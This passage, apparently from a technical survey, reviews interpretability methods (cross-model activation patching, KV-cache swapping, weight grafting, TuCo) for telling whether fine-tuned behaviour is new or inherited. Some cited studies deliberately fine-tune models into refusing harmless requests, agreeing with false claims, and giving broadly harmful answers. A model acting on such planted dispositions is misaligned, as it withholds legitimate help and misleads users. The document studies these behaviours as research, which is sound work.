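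Cross-model patching finds only what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning changed neither a head nor any of its inputs, the head's output is the same in both models, so copying it from one to the other has no effect, even if the verdict depends entirely on that head. Researchers would therefore need ablation or patching within each model to find a completely inherited route.

Copying an activation from the fine-tuned model into the starting model tests whether that activation is enough to produce the new behaviour. The reverse copy tests whether the fine-tuned model needs the altered activation.

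### Why a failed transfer is ambiguous

A patch works only if the recipient's later layers use the activation the same way the donor's do. For example, a patch could fail between two networks that both detect that a script is malicious but store the result in different places.

| Network | Activation | Weights that read it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Fine-tuned model | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | 4 |
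| Starting model with the fine-tuned activation | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 0 |

The patch fails even though both models encode the same information and produce the same classification. A transfer can also fail because the behaviour needs several components and the researcher copied only one, or because the model before fine-tuning lacks the later part of the circuit. Only the last of these causes would mean that fine-tuning created part of the circuit.

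A successful transfer is more informative, because an activation in the wrong format would rarely produce the right answer on many different inputs. But with only two labels, a patch can succeed by pushing every input towards the same label, so a good test checks that the patch helps the recipient model tell the classes apart.

Fine-tuning begins from the starting model's weights, so the two models probably encode information compatibly, but this needs checking. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) checked it for models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, using a standard measure of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. In three families of models, the measure was at least 0.97 out of 1 for the tokens of the text. At the last token, it was typically between 0.65 and 0.85. But this measure ignores rotations of the activation space, so it would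 give the two networks in the table a perfect score.

Training a probe on one model and testing it on the other is a more relevant check. Laubrock reports the results as *d′*, which depends on how often a score ranks a pair of inputs, one from each class, in the right order. A *d′* of 0 means the order is right 50% of the time, 1 means 76%, and a negative value means it is usually wrong. Moving the probe between models lowered *d′* by at most 0.15 on average for the tokens of the text, but by 0.7 to 1.9 at the last token in the top third of the layers. The encoding of a single head's output is therefore more likely to prevent it from transferring at the last token in those layers.

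A patched model can also behave unlike either original. One of Laubrock's models, Apertus, had a *d′* of 0.43 on textbook summaries before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 afterwards. Copying fine-tuned activations into the earlier model at layer 12, at the tokens after the text, lowered its *d′* to −0.48. This drop is nearly 200% of the difference between the two models. The patch can't have carried over twice what training had changed, so some of the effect must come from combining the models.

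Even a clean transfer doesn't show which weights fine-tuning changed. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components. If fine-tuning changed only a head in layer 3, and an unchanged head in layer 12 reads its output, copying the layer 12 head's output can transfer the whole behaviour. Testing the weights themselves requires weight grafting, which copies parameters instead of activations.

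### One circuit in four models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching in a study of how language models keep track of objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "the key is in Box R, the lamp is in Box S", and ends with "Box R contains the", which the model should complete with "key". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

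The study covered Llama-7B, an early Meta model without instruction training, and three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations with users. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were both fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat without it. Arithmetic has no obvious connection with boxes, yet both arithmetic models were right 82% of the time, compared with 66% for Llama.

The researchers found Llama's circuit by path patching backwards from the answer. It has four groups of heads:

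- 40 heads at the last token, which attend to the right object
- 7 heads at the last token, which tell the first group where to attend
- 20 heads at the box label in the question
- 5 heads at the earlier mention of that label

The researchers began with 90 heads and removed those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's performance, leaving 72. A head counts once for each token position where it matters, so L11H23 appears three times. All the MLP blocks stay in the circuit. With all heads outside the circuit set to their average outputs, the circuit matched Llama's accuracy of 66%.

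The circuit was faithful but not complete. Removing the first group of heads reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero, but the whole model still scored 19% without them. Heads outside the circuit evidently do some of the same work or can take it over.

Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models without changing the selection:

| Model | Further training | Whole model | Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
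|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, no LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position had an accuracy of at most 0.01, so the original circuit's heads still work after fine-tuning. But the faithfulness scores are weaker evidence about the source of the improvement than they seem, because faithfulness would have been 0.66/0.82, or 0.80, even if arithmetic training had not improved the circuit at all. The circuit's accuracy rose by 0.07 in Goat and 0.06 in FLoat, while the whole model's accuracy rose by 0.16. More than half of the gain therefore depended on heads outside the original circuit.

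### The larger circuits after arithmetic training

Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch and found a circuit of 175 heads in each. Both circuits had the same four groups at the same token positions as Llama's, and they describe both as roughly supersets of it. The overlaps they give for each group add up to 54 of Llama's 72 heads in both models. Fine-tuning thus kept 75% of the original circuit, but those heads make up only 31% of each new one.

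Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit. Circuit size alone is weak evidence for this, because path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff. They chose to start with 200 heads in the arithmetic models and only 90 in Llama, and pruning removed a similar share from each.

In the more revealing reverse test, they ran Goat's circuit in Llama, which had no arithmetic training. The circuit's accuracy there was 77%, compared with 66% for both the whole model and Llama's own circuit. FLoat's circuit scored 69%. Some of the heads that fine-tuning supposedly added must therefore have been useful in Llama already. Prakash and colleagues suspect that Llama also contains heads that work against the right answer, and that ablating everything outside Goat's circuit removes them. If so, fine-tuning reweighted at least part of the larger circuit rather than creating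 it.

### What each group of heads does

To check whether the heads' work had changed, Prakash and colleagues tested what information each group carries. Patching between two prompts in the same model can distinguish an object from its label and its position. They used a separate kind of prompt for each possibility, but a single invented pair can show the logic:

- Recipient: the key is in Box R, the lamp in Box S and the coin in Box T. The question is about Box R.
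- Donor: the map is in Box T, the rope in Box R and the vase in Box S. The question is about Box S.

| What the copied heads carry | New answer in the recipient |
|---|---|
| The right object | Vase |
| The label in the question | Lamp, from the recipient's Box S |
| The position of the right object | Coin, the recipient's third object |

For each group of heads in Llama, the researchers trained a mask to select the heads that produced the predicted answer, then tested the selected heads on 500 new examples. All 40 heads that attend to the object carried the object itself. Five of the seven heads that direct them and 14 of the 20 heads at the label in the question carried the object's position. The role of the five heads in the remaining group is unclear.

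Llama therefore seems to work out the right object's position in the list, send that position to the last token and use it to fetch the object. Further tests suggest that it determines position by counting statements about boxes, not words. Putting irrelevant text at the start of the donor prompt hardly affected the transfer of position, but an extra statement about a box weakened it.

Each group of heads had the same role in all three fine-tuned models. The heads that fetch the object did so better in all three, and the heads that carry its position improved in FLoat.

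### Moving the improvement into Llama

To find which step accounted for the higher accuracy, Prakash and colleagues gave Llama and an arithmetic model the same prompt. They then copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the arithmetic model's own larger circuit into Llama. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama to the arithmetic models' accuracy. Copying those of the heads that send the position to the last token also helped a lot, but less.

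The first result shows stronger transfer but is weaker evidence about where the route came from. The fetching heads come near the end of the route, so their outputs include any improvement made by earlier heads. Once they have written the vector for "key", Llama only has to turn it into the word "key", which it must be able to do for any task. The heads that carry the position come earlier, and their outputs help only if Llama's own fetching heads can use the better position to find the object. The second result is therefore better evidence that Llama already had the later part of the route.

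Prakash and colleagues copied activations only into Llama. This shows that the improved outputs are sufficient in Llama, but not that they are necessary in the arithmetic models. The starting model could also already do the task more than half the time, as in Gupta and Gupta's nine-recipe audit, so an inherited mechanism was more likely from the outset.

### Swapping cached keys and values in both directions

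An attention head compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key to set its weights, then uses those weights to combine the tokens' values. Language models store the keys and values in a key-value cache so they don't have to recompute them for every new token. In an ordinary transformer, earlier tokens can affect later ones only through this cache.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped these caches to find out whether fine-tuning acts mainly on how a model processes the prompt or on how it generates the answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA. All three starting models had already had instruction training. (Most of Qwen3.5's attention layers keep a running summary instead of separate keys and values, so the researchers swapped the summary.) Each model learned 12 behaviours of three kinds:

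- **Conventions:** answering in German, writing without capitals, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer
- **Dispositions:** agreeing with false claims, and three versions of giving broadly harmful answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice
- **Capabilities:** extracting data into records in a house style, parsing requests into a formal notation, and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words

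The researchers copied the donor's cache for all of the prompt except its last token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer so far. All three would give the same result for a classifier with a one-word verdict, because the recipient always computes the first word of the answer with its own weights, using the donor's cache for everything before the last prompt token.

Swapping in both directions tests whether the fine-tuned cache is sufficient for the behaviour and whether the fine-tuned model relies on it. Loos and Eberle combine the two tests in a table, where "weights" means the fine-tuned weights that act while the model generates the answer:

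| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache is sufficient** | Behaviour is in the cache: German, no capitals, refusal, step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models, harmful answers, agreeing with false claims | Cache and weights each suffice: step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **Cache is insufficient** | Cache and weights are both necessary: harmful answers in Qwen when the patch omits the last prompt token | Behaviour is in the weights: data records, formal parsing, Georgian and Hungarian |

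The reasoning is the same as for the earlier network with heads A and B, with the cache and the weights in place of the heads. A test in only one direction could not distinguish behaviours in the same row or column.

Conventions and dispositions mostly transferred with the cache. For instance, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers 7.2% of the time. The starting model gave none on its own, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it received the fine-tuned cache for both the prompt and the answer. Some transfers were incomplete. Writing without capitals reached only about 48% in Qwen2.5, and agreement with false claims depended on copying more of the cache.

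Moving activations mostly did not transfer capabilities, although the pronunciation tasks transferred in part. Replacing the fine-tuned model's cache also harmed performance on those tasks less, except when the researchers replaced the cache for the answer as well as the prompt. Some of the harm from replacing the cache was a general breakdown in the model's output. In the formal parsing task, 17% to 41% of the answers ended in meaningless repetition, so a fall in accuracy there doesn't show that the replaced cache had specifically carried the skill.

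### A few positions carry most of the effect

Loos and Eberle also extended the copied cache one token at a time. They measured whether the recipient's predictions were closer to those of the fine-tuned model or the starting model:

```
proximity = D_start / (D_start + D_tuned)
```

*D_start* and *D_tuned* are the average differences between the patched model's predictions and those of the starting and fine-tuned models. The score is 0 if the predictions match the starting model's and 1 if they match the fine-tuned model's. If *D_start* is 0.3 and *D_tuned* is 0.1, the score is 0.75. It would also be 0.75 if they were 3 and 1, so a change in the score can mean that the patched model has moved away from both. The researchers therefore use the score to supplement counts of actual behaviours.

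For conventions and dispositions, most of the movement came at a few tokens, some in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and others in the formatting just before the answer. Copying the cache for the user's text mostly made little further difference. In Qwen3.5, which had no system prompt, the starting model's predictions had moved at most 17% of the way by the end of the user's text. Almost all the change came at the nine formatting tokens that followed.

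The tokens with the largest effects were the same in every training example, which may be why fine-tuning could attach a general behaviour to them. Patching only the script's tokens in a script classifier could therefore miss a change that fine-tuning made at the surrounding instruction or formatting tokens.

### The learning rate changes the result

These findings depend on how strongly the researchers fine-tuned the models. Their main experiments used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 10⁻⁵. At that rate, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it received the starting model's cache. At 10⁻⁴, 64% of its answers were still in German with that cache, and at 2 × 10⁻⁴, 86% were. The starting model answered in German 78% to 97% of the time when it received the fine-tuned cache, across all the learning rates. After stronger training, either the fine-tuned cache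 or the fine-tuned weights were therefore enough to produce the habit.

Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, had a similar effect at learning rates about eight times lower. At the highest rate, the fine-tuned models answered in German at least 97% of the time, but the starting model did so only 21% of the time when given their cache. All these experiments used the same starting model, which could write German, so the transfer clearly failed for some reason other than a missing ability.

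For data records and formal parsing, a higher learning rate did not help, and none of the answers were right at 10⁻⁴. Both tasks depend on names and codes that appeared only in the training data, so the starting model could not have known them. One can reasonably conclude that fine-tuning created that knowledge, but the evidence comes as much from the design of the tasks as from the failed transfer. Loos and Eberle also note that caches can carry reasoning skills when optimised to do so, so their result describes only what ordinary fine-tuning puts in the cache.

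### What a transfer shows about origin

A successful transfer shows that the starting model can already express a behaviour when given the right internal state, but not that it would produce that state by itself. In most of these experiments, the starting model almost never displayed the behaviour until it received the fine-tuned model's cache. Loos and Eberle note that an explicit instruction could produce many of the behaviours, including all four conventions, about as well as fine-tuning did. They suggest that fine-tuning may act like steering written into the model's representation of the prompt.

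If patching activations from the fine-tuned classifier into the starting model makes it call a script malicious, the starting model can evidently produce that verdict from the information in those activations. The part of the circuit after the patch may therefore be inherited. Fine-tuning may still have created the detector before the patch that supplied the information.

Laubrock's experiments on true and false statements come closest to separating the two parts in a classification task. Some statements contained a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Before supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 and Apertus called nearly all of these false, although a probe at the last token could tell the true ones from the false ones perfectly. Fine-tuning repaired the answers. Laubrock then copied the residual stream between the versions at different layers and positions, with these results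 on 100 pairs of statements:

| | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| *d′* before fine-tuning | 0.34 | −0.86 |
| *d′* after fine-tuning | 3.09 | 3.64 |
| Largest share of the repair transferred by the statement's tokens | 82%, at layer 12 | 23%, at layers 12 and 14 |
| Share transferred at layer 10 by the tokens after the statement | 36% | 96% |

Both models have 32 layers, so in OLMo 2 the original model's last 20 layers could reach mostly correct verdicts once they received the fine-tuned model's representation of the statement. Because the question came first in the prompt, that representation could already have contained the answer. Laubrock checked this by putting the statement before the question, and the statement's tokens still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12. This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and that the original model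 could already turn the new representation into a verdict.

The result for Apertus is harder to interpret. The original model's last 22 layers could produce the right verdict from the fine-tuned model's activations at the tokens after the statement. Those tokens include the cue for the answer, so their activations might already contain the verdict, or only evidence that the original layers still have to evaluate.

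## Moving weights between the two models

Copying an activation transfers everything that earlier components contributed to it, for one input at a time, whereas copying weights transfers only a computation, which the recipient applies to its own activations on every input. In the earlier example where fine-tuning changed only a head in layer 3, copying the weights of the layer 12 head that reads its output would change nothing, because those weights are the same in both models. Moving weights therefore shows which of fine-tuning's changes are responsible for the behaviour.

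### Grafting and resetting

Weight grafting begins with the starting model and gives some of its weights their fine-tuned values. Resetting begins with the fine-tuned model and returns some of its weights to their old values. In both cases a mask marks the chosen weights with a 1 and all others with a 0:

```
grafted weight = w_start + mask × (w_tuned - w_start)
reset weight   = w_tuned - mask × (w_tuned - w_start)
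```

Grafting tests whether a set of changes is sufficient for the new behaviour, and resetting tests whether those changes are necessary. Resetting one set of weights produces the same model as grafting all the others.

The results for different sets needn't add up to 100%, because the effects of changes along the same route can multiply. Suppose the margin is the product of a detector's weight, which fine-tuning raises from 1 to 2, and the weight of the component that reads it, which rises from 1 to 3. The margin then rises from 1 to 6. Grafting only the first change raises the margin to 2, which recovers 20% of the gain, and grafting only the second raises it to 3, which recovers 40%. Resetting only the first loses 60% of the gain, and resetting only the second loses 80%. The grafts therefore add up to 60% of the gain and the resets to 140%.

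### A few thousand weights in a text classifier

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) searched for the smallest graft that would turn a general model into a good classifier. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on 13 tasks such as judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

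They started the search with a mask of the 0.001% of weights that had moved furthest, then ran 100 steps of gradient descent to reduce the grafted model's errors on the task. Gradient descent can't adjust a mask that is strictly 0 or 1, so they trained a continuous score for each weight and converted it to a value between 0 and 1. The final masks contained at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500. The table shows results for four of the tasks, with the larger training sets.

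| Task | Fine-tuned accuracy | Grafted accuracy | Inputs given the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.3% | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| News topics | 92.7% | 91.1% | 95.1% |
| Does this text answer the question? | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 81.8% | 78.0% | 86.4% |

With these training sets, the grafted models kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. But this percentage includes accuracy the starting model already had. If fine-tuning raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, a grafted model that reached 85.5% would keep 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy but only 55% of the improvement.

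The grafted models were also less overconfident than the fully fine-tuned ones. On single-sentence tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.5 points to 2.5. Panigrahi and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for a practical classifier. It also suggests that the grafts produced smaller margins than full fine-tuning, so they probably recovered less of the margin than of the accuracy.

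Choosing weights by their effect on labelled examples is itself a form of training, so the search might assemble a solution that the fine-tuned model doesn't use. Random sets of the same size did much worse, and the grafted models usually agreed with the fine-tuned ones, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Whether a small region could be found also depended partly on how the model was trained. After training on one task with AdamW, a very common optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), the researchers found no small graft that worked well unless they had penalised weight movement during training.

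To compare regions for different tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together and found a separate mask for each task. The masks overlapped very little, though somewhat more for similar tasks, such as those using two sets of reviews. Grafting one task's region mostly helped only that task and closely related ones. Grafting the combined regions for a group of tasks recovered around 70% of the group's gain in accuracy.

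These separate regions don't imply separate circuits. The masks mark only the weights that take their fine-tuned values, and the other 99.99% or so of each grafted model's weights are the same as the starting model's. Two tasks could easily use the same inherited heads and differ only in a few changed weights that feed those heads.

### Testing the same weights both ways

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, grafted and reset the same groups of weights. Their classifiers sort images instead of text and are versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Fine-tuning changed only the last six blocks of the image encoder. One group contained the attention weights that determine what a head outputs, given where it attends, and the other contained the MLP weights.

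| Task | Accuracy before and after | Attention: gain recovered by grafting | Attention: points lost by resetting | MLP: gain recovered by grafting | MLP: points lost by resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6%, 98.5% | 81% | 0.0 | 99% | 1.4 |
| Satellite images | 47.0%, 97.7% | 87% | 1.0 | 96% | 2.4 |
| Flowers | 78.7%, 99.0% | 55% | 1.5 | 86% | 5.0 |
| Aircraft | 31.1%, 74.3% | 43% | 6.1 | 68% | 12.7 |

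On the charts, a researcher who only reset the attention weights would have concluded that fine-tuning's changes to them didn't matter, although those changes alone could supply most of the gain in accuracy. The pattern resembles the network in which either of two heads suffices. But resetting the weights did lower the average margin between the right class and its closest competitor, from 7.6 to 6.1, so the attention changes were contributing even when the effect wasn't visible in accuracy. The attention graft also recovered much less of the gain in margin than of the gain in accuracy, only 22% to 28% across the experiments.

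As a control, Liao and colleagues grafted ten random sets with the same number of weights in each layer, about a sixth of the total. On the charts, these recovered 56% of the improvement in loss (the quantity that training reduces), compared with 75% for the attention weights. The choice of weights matters, but the new ability is spread widely enough that a random sixth of the changes recovers more than half of the improvement.

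### Large changes and important changes

Panigrahi and colleagues found that the weights that moved most were not the ones that mattered most. Small grafts chosen by movement alone did much worse than those found by their search. *Frames2LoRA* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a model that answers questions about video. Removing large adapters from some early layers barely changed the score, while removing the adapters from several later layers lowered it more.

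*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning changed the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. But exchanging a fifth of the layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version changed scores on a broad multiple-choice test by at most 0.003. The weight changes appear to come from a different fine-tuning run than the exchanged layers, so the two results are only loosely comparable. The score changes are also too small to show which layers matter.

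Removing adapters can point to different layers depending on the measure. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that removing adapters from the middle-to-late layers changed a reasoning model's output probabilities most. By contrast, in *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained adapters in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then removed those above a chosen layer. With the best cut-offs, around layers 15 to 20 of 32, accuracy on maths problems rose slightly, from 73.1% to 74.3%, and exact answers to questions about several documents rose from 73.1% to 74.1%.

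The two results are compatible, because an adapter can change how a model words an answer without changing whether the answer is correct. Chen, Yao and colleagues found that removing the upper adapters sometimes made the wording less like the reference answers. Their tasks required written answers, so a classifier might behave differently. The experiment is still useful evidence about origin, because the original upper layers could turn the adapted lower layers' output into a correct answer. That part of the computation therefore did not have to come from fine-tuning.

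### Changing the weights from token to token

An ordinary graft uses the same mixture of weights for the whole input. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, instead choose a mixture for each token:

```
weight of component c at token t = w_start(c)   if mask(c, t) = 0
                                   w_tuned(c)   if mask(c, t) = 1
```

They fine-tuned four models, including versions of Gemma and Llama 3, on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then gave each model a sentence that named one actor and should end with the other. The table shows the results of using all the fine-tuned weights at some tokens and the original weights at the rest.

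| Tokens processed with fine-tuned weights | Recall of the new facts |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model |
| First actor's name only | Partial, good in some models and sentences |
| Last token only | Partial, stronger in Gemma and Llama |
| All tokens except those two groups | Close to zero |

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name tests whether the old weights can read the new information. The fine-tuned weights add the fact to the keys and values at that name, and the original weights process everything that follows. When this graft works, the starting model must already be able to find the fact there and turn it into an answer. (Loos and Eberle's cache swaps test something very similar.)

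Using the fine-tuned weights only at the last token reverses the arrangement. The earlier tokens contain nothing that fine-tuning added, so the fact must come from the new weights at the last token. Copying the last token's residual stream from the fine-tuned model could not have separated these two pathways, because that vector would include information from both.

Nief and colleagues also separated learning the facts from learning the sentence form. They trained a control model on sentences of the same form without the facts it would need, then grafted weights from the fully trained model into it at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the MLP weights and the attention output weights together had almost the same effect as grafting everything. A similar control for a script classifier would be trained on the same scripts and prompt format, but to label a harmless property. If grafting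 some weights into this control made it detect malicious scripts, those weights would be specific to that judgement.

The evidence has limits for classification because the task was recalling facts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the five most probable next tokens, which would be far too lenient with two labels. Some grafted models also put most of their probability on common words like "the", which is another reason to check the label logits separately.

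### Measuring fine-tuning's part in one response

These experiments average over many inputs. TuCo (short for "tuning contribution"), the measure that Nuti and colleagues developed, describes a single response. It builds on their method of giving the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of each layer the same residual stream. If *x* is the stream entering layer *l* in the fine-tuned model's run, then

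```
P_l  = what the pretrained layer l adds to x
F_l  = what the fine-tuned layer l adds to x, minus P_l
TuCo = |sum of F_l| / (|sum of P_l| + |sum of F_l|)
```

The sums cover all layers at the last token, and |·| is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the pretrained parts add up to (3, −1) and the fine-tuning parts to (1, 0), TuCo is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2.

Nuti and colleagues checked that TuCo is higher on chats, which resemble fine-tuning data, than on ordinary web text. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat scored higher than randomly chosen web text at least 89% of the time. TuCo also tended to fall on prompts designed to get around safety training. They then multiplied every *F* by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 to test whether the fine-tuning part affects behaviour. They could raise or lower the models' agreement with various opinions by choosing the factor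 separately for each set of yes-or-no questions.

TuCo can detect changes that a comparison of final outputs would miss. As the number of example refusals before a harmless question in a prompt increased, the difference between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' final vectors at first shrank, but TuCo grew.

However, TuCo can be low even when fine-tuning had a substantial influence on the answer. In the example with heads in layers 3 and 12, TuCo counts the layer 12 head's whole response as pretrained, even though the starting model would not have produced it. Fine-tuning parts from different layers can also cancel in the sum.

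The score has no direction either, so it can't show whether fine-tuning pushed a script towards "malicious" or "benign". Multiplying each *F* by *u*, the difference between the two label vectors, would show this by giving the direct contribution of that layer's weight changes to the margin.

### Switching on an old route or completing a new one

A weight change can produce a new behaviour either by enabling a route that already existed or by supplying a missing part. We can't determine which from the size or location of the change.

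Sun and colleagues test each component in two ways. They copy its fine-tuned weights into the starting model and, separately, its activation from the fine-tuned model on the same input. A component with a large activation effect but a small weight effect is mainly passing on changes made elsewhere. In their study of instruction following, this comparison pointed to early components as possible sources and to middle-layer heads that gather the signal. For attention heads, they copy only the query and output weights, since several heads may share the key and value weights. The test could therefore miss a change in the shared weights.

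Even together, the two tests can't show whether fine-tuning created the circuit or the classifier inherited it from the starting model. In two hypothetical classifiers, fine-tuning changes only head H, which is inactive in the starting model. In the first classifier, a detector that predates fine-tuning recognises malicious scripts, but it affects the verdict only if H is active. Fine-tuning makes H active on every script. In the second, no such detector is connected to the verdict, and fine-tuning makes H active only on malicious scripts. The table shows the margins on a malicious script.

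| Model | H switches on an old route | H carries the evidence itself |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2 | −2 |
| Fine-tuned model | +4 | +4 |
| Starting model with H's fine-tuned weights | +4 | +4 |
| Starting model with H's fine-tuned activation from the same script | +4 | +4 |
| Starting model with H's fine-tuned activation from the benign partner | +4 | −2 |

The test in the last row separates them. It uses cross-model patching, but takes the activation from the benign member of a matched pair. That activation contains the switch, if there is one, but no evidence that the script is malicious. If the starting model still gives the right verdict, its old weights must be carrying the evidence. The researcher should also make this patch while running the benign script. The margin should stay at −2; if it rises to +4 as well, H is pushing every script towards "malicious".

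When fine-tuning has changed many components, the patch has to copy their activations together, and it may restore only part of the fine-tuned model's difference in margin between malicious and benign scripts. If it restores 40%, for example, unchanged parts of the network probably carry some of the evidence and changed parts carry the rest. Self-repair can distort this percentage.

As with other successful transfers, a positive result doesn't show that the starting model ever used the old route. To show that, researchers need inputs that activate the route without anything transferred from the fine-tuned model. The base models that followed hints in plain text but not in chat format passed this kind of test.

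If the result in the last row is negative but grafting H's weights succeeds, this suggests instead that fine-tuning created the link that carries the evidence to the verdict, but that everything H reads was already available in the starting model, since the grafted model computes it with the old weights.

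## Experiments in which the answer is known in advance

With an ordinary language model, researchers can't confirm whether fine-tuning created a circuit or inherited it, because nobody knows exactly which circuits the starting model contained. Some experiments avoid this problem by starting with a model whose abilities the researchers chose themselves. Others study a planted behaviour that the model could not have learned from ordinary text.

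### A counter compiled from a program

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) first built models without training them, using Tracr, which translates a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer. One program counted the letter "a" in a string, so the resulting model had a circuit for counting a's and none for counting b's. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's.

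Some of the training sets contained a shortcut, because the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount. If that amount were 3, two rules would fit the training data equally well:

```
shortcut:       answer = (number of a's) + 3
real counting:  answer = (number of b's)
```

For a string with four a's and seven b's, both rules give 7. For a string with four a's and two b's, the shortcut still gives 7, but the right answer is 2. The model's answers on strings that break the pattern therefore show which rule it learned.

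| Learning rate | Shortcut in the training strings | Accuracy on strings that fit the shortcut | Accuracy on other strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | Always | 100% | 0.7% |
| 10⁻¹ | Never | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻² | Always | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| 10⁻² | Never | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 10⁻³ | Always | 94.3% | 2.2% |
| 10⁻³ | Never | 1.2% | 27.2% |

When every training string fitted the shortcut, the model learned the shortcut at all three rates. Jain and colleagues call this a wrapped capability, in which the old route still counts a's and a small added transformation, the wrapper, turns that count into the new answer. These models still attended to the a's, and deleting a single weight raised their accuracy at counting a's by over 60%. They still gave a range of answers after the deletion, so the improvement didn't come from repeating one common count.

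Without the shortcut, the outcome depended on the learning rate. At 10⁻³ the model mostly failed to learn the task. At 10⁻² it learned to attend to b's but continued to attend to a's as well. At 10⁻¹ it counted b's perfectly, but fine-tuning damaged its old way of picking out a's so badly that further training at a low rate couldn't restore it. In both successful models, fine-tuning created a way of picking out b's, but the models could have inherited the later steps, which turn the selected letters into a number.

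A second program found the letter with a given rank, such as the fifth largest, by sorting the letters in the first layer and reading off the answer in the third. The model was then fine-tuned to find a letter with a different rank. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, it kept the sorting step, changed only the reading step, and scored 91.1% on strings without a shortcut. At 10⁻¹, it scored 99.3% on such strings even though fine-tuning had disrupted the sorting. High accuracy on these strings therefore did not show that the model had kept the inherited sorting step. On strings that fitted a shortcut, which neither model had trained on, the model with intact sorting scored 82.6% and the other scored 34.5%.

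### Models that learned a synthetic grammar

Compiled weights are unusually sparse, and the researchers had to add a little noise to them before fine-tuning ran smoothly. They therefore repeated the experiment with models that had learned from data. The new models had about 3 million parameters and were trained on five tasks using strings from an artificial grammar, including counting a letter's occurrences and finding its position.

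To control how much each model learned about b's before fine-tuning, the researchers varied the share of counting examples that involved counting b's, from 0.1% to 30%. They then fine-tuned the models to count b's, often on strings with exactly one more b than a, where a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. Models that had rarely counted b's before did well only on strings where this shortcut worked. Models that had counted them more often learned to count b's properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings didn't fit the pattern.

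In the models that relied on the shortcut, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's and reduced performance on the new task. The researchers chose these neurons by how much their removal should help with counting a's, so some improvement was expected. The small number of neurons needed and the harm to the new task are more informative. Pruning worked this well only after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. In most conditions, a probe could still read the number of a's from the models' activations.

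An old ability could seem to be missing with one prompt but not with another. In one experiment, three tokens all meant "count", but the fine-tuning data, which trained the model to count b's, used only one of them. The model then failed to count a's when the prompt used that token. It still counted a's perfectly when the prompt used either of the other two, provided it had seen enough examples of counting b's before fine-tuning.

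### Reviving an ability with a little training

If fine-tuning has only hidden an ability, a little further training on the old task should bring it back. Jain and colleagues call this reverse fine-tuning. The test needs a comparison model that never had the ability, because almost any model could eventually learn the task. In their experiment, the task was counting a's, and the comparison model had learned to count b's but not a's.

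Models with plenty of earlier training on b's recovered the ability to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with little such training needed about 3,000 steps, while the comparison model needed about 4,500 and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. For the models with little training on b's, a reduction of one third is modest, so the pruning result is stronger evidence that the old mechanism survived. Fine-tuning on deliberately wrong answers to prompts about a's didn't make the ability much harder to recover.

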